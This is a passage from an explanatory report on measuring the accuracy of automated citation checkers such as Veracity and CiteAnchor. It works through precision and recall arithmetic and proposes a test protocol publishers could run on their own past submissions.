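The example is rough, partly because the tests counted wrong details as well as invented works. Real reference lists contain many genuine works with wrong details, and a checker would flag a lot of these too. This would add to the staff's workload but help authors correct their references. The example also assumes that each flag takes five minutes. If staff could settle most flags in one minute by opening a link, the work would drop to about 15 hours a year with CiteAnchor and 340 with RefChecker.

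Staff could save time by starting with the manuscripts that have the most flags, because invalid references tend to cluster. Eleven of the 13 that İlter found were in two papers. At CiteAnchor's false-positive rate, a list of 40 valid references would get 0.75 false flags on average. If false flags occurred at random, only about 4% of such lists would get three or more, so three flags would be a good reason to check the whole list. But false flags also cluster, such as when an author cites many works in another language.

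### What is known about Veracity's accuracy

Very little is known about Veracity's accuracy, because no independent test appears to be public. Morley, who calls the problem of faulty references "entirely solvable" with simple automated checks, has published examples only of references that Veracity caught. These can't show how many faulty references it misses or how many sound ones it flags.

*Nature*'s news team counted publications, not individual references, when it reported 65 confirmed cases among the 100 top-ranked publications. A publication with ten flags would count as a success even if only one of them was right, so the precision of the flags could be lower than 65%. Suppose each of the 100 publications had five flagged references. The precision would be 13% (65 of 500) if one flag was right in each of the 65 publications, and 65% (325 of 500) if all five were.

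Veracity's flags were also most likely to be right in these top-ranked publications, so an editor who checks every flag in ordinary manuscripts can expect a smaller share to be right than in the top 100.

The figure isn't Veracity's recall either, because nobody checked the remaining publications by hand. The top 100 would include 81% of the publications with an invalid reference if the whole sample had 80 of them, but only a third if it had 200. These percentages would measure the ranking, since Veracity may also have flagged invalid references in publications outside the top 100.

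Veracity searches the web as well as scholarly databases, and there is indirect evidence that this may help its accuracy. When Tong and colleagues turned off CiteAnchor's web search engines, its F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.73. But CiteAudit also searches the web, and its results still varied greatly with the model used, so a buyer can't predict from Veracity's design how many references it will flag.

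### A test a buyer could run

A publisher can measure a checker's accuracy on its own past submissions. The publisher should choose about 200 manuscripts at random, including rejected ones, and use the authors' original files from before copy-editing. It also needs to check that its confidentiality rules allow sending these manuscripts to the supplier.

Before running the test, the publisher should decide what counts as a flag and when a flag is correct. It makes sense to record results separately for invalid references, real works with wrong details, and sound references. A checker that is good at finding wrong journal names may be poor at finding invented papers, and a single accuracy figure would hide this.

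Staff should then check every flag by hand. At 40 references per manuscript, the test would cover 8,000 references. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of the valid ones and finds most of the roughly 40 invalid ones, there will be about 200 flags, which would take 17 hours to check at five minutes each. A test this size could estimate the false-positive rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if false flags cluster in certain manuscripts. If the checker flags thousands of references, staff can check a random sample of a few hundred.

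Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to find the invalid references that the checker missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged references does not help much. If staff examined 300 and found them all valid, up to 1% of the unflagged references could still be invalid. In a test of this size, that would be about 80 references, twice the total number of invalid references expected.

A second checker gives a better estimate of how many invalid references the first one missed. For example, if Veracity finds 30 confirmed invalid references and a free tool finds 24, 20 of which Veracity also found, this suggests that Veracity's recall is about 83% and that there are about 36 invalid references in total. The true recall is probably lower, because tools that search the same databases tend to miss the same references.

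The publisher can also plant about 100 faulty references in copies of the manuscripts without telling the supplier which ones they are. These should include invented papers, chimeric references with a working identifier, and real papers with the wrong authors. The publisher should use current language models to generate the invented papers, since older models may make mistakes that are easier to spot. If the checker caught 90 of the 100, its recall on such references would probably be between 83% and 94%. The publisher should report this figure separately from the results for real submissions, because GPT-5.2's results in the CiteAudit test show how misleading artificial references can be.

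A good test also includes some correct references that are hard to check, such as translated titles, old books and reports without a DOI. These may cause most of the false positives at a journal that publishes in several languages.

The contract should require the supplier to tell the publisher when it changes the underlying model, and the publisher should then repeat at least part of the test. Results can also change when the model's name stays the same. In the HALLMARK test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of sound references in May 2026 and 15% in September.
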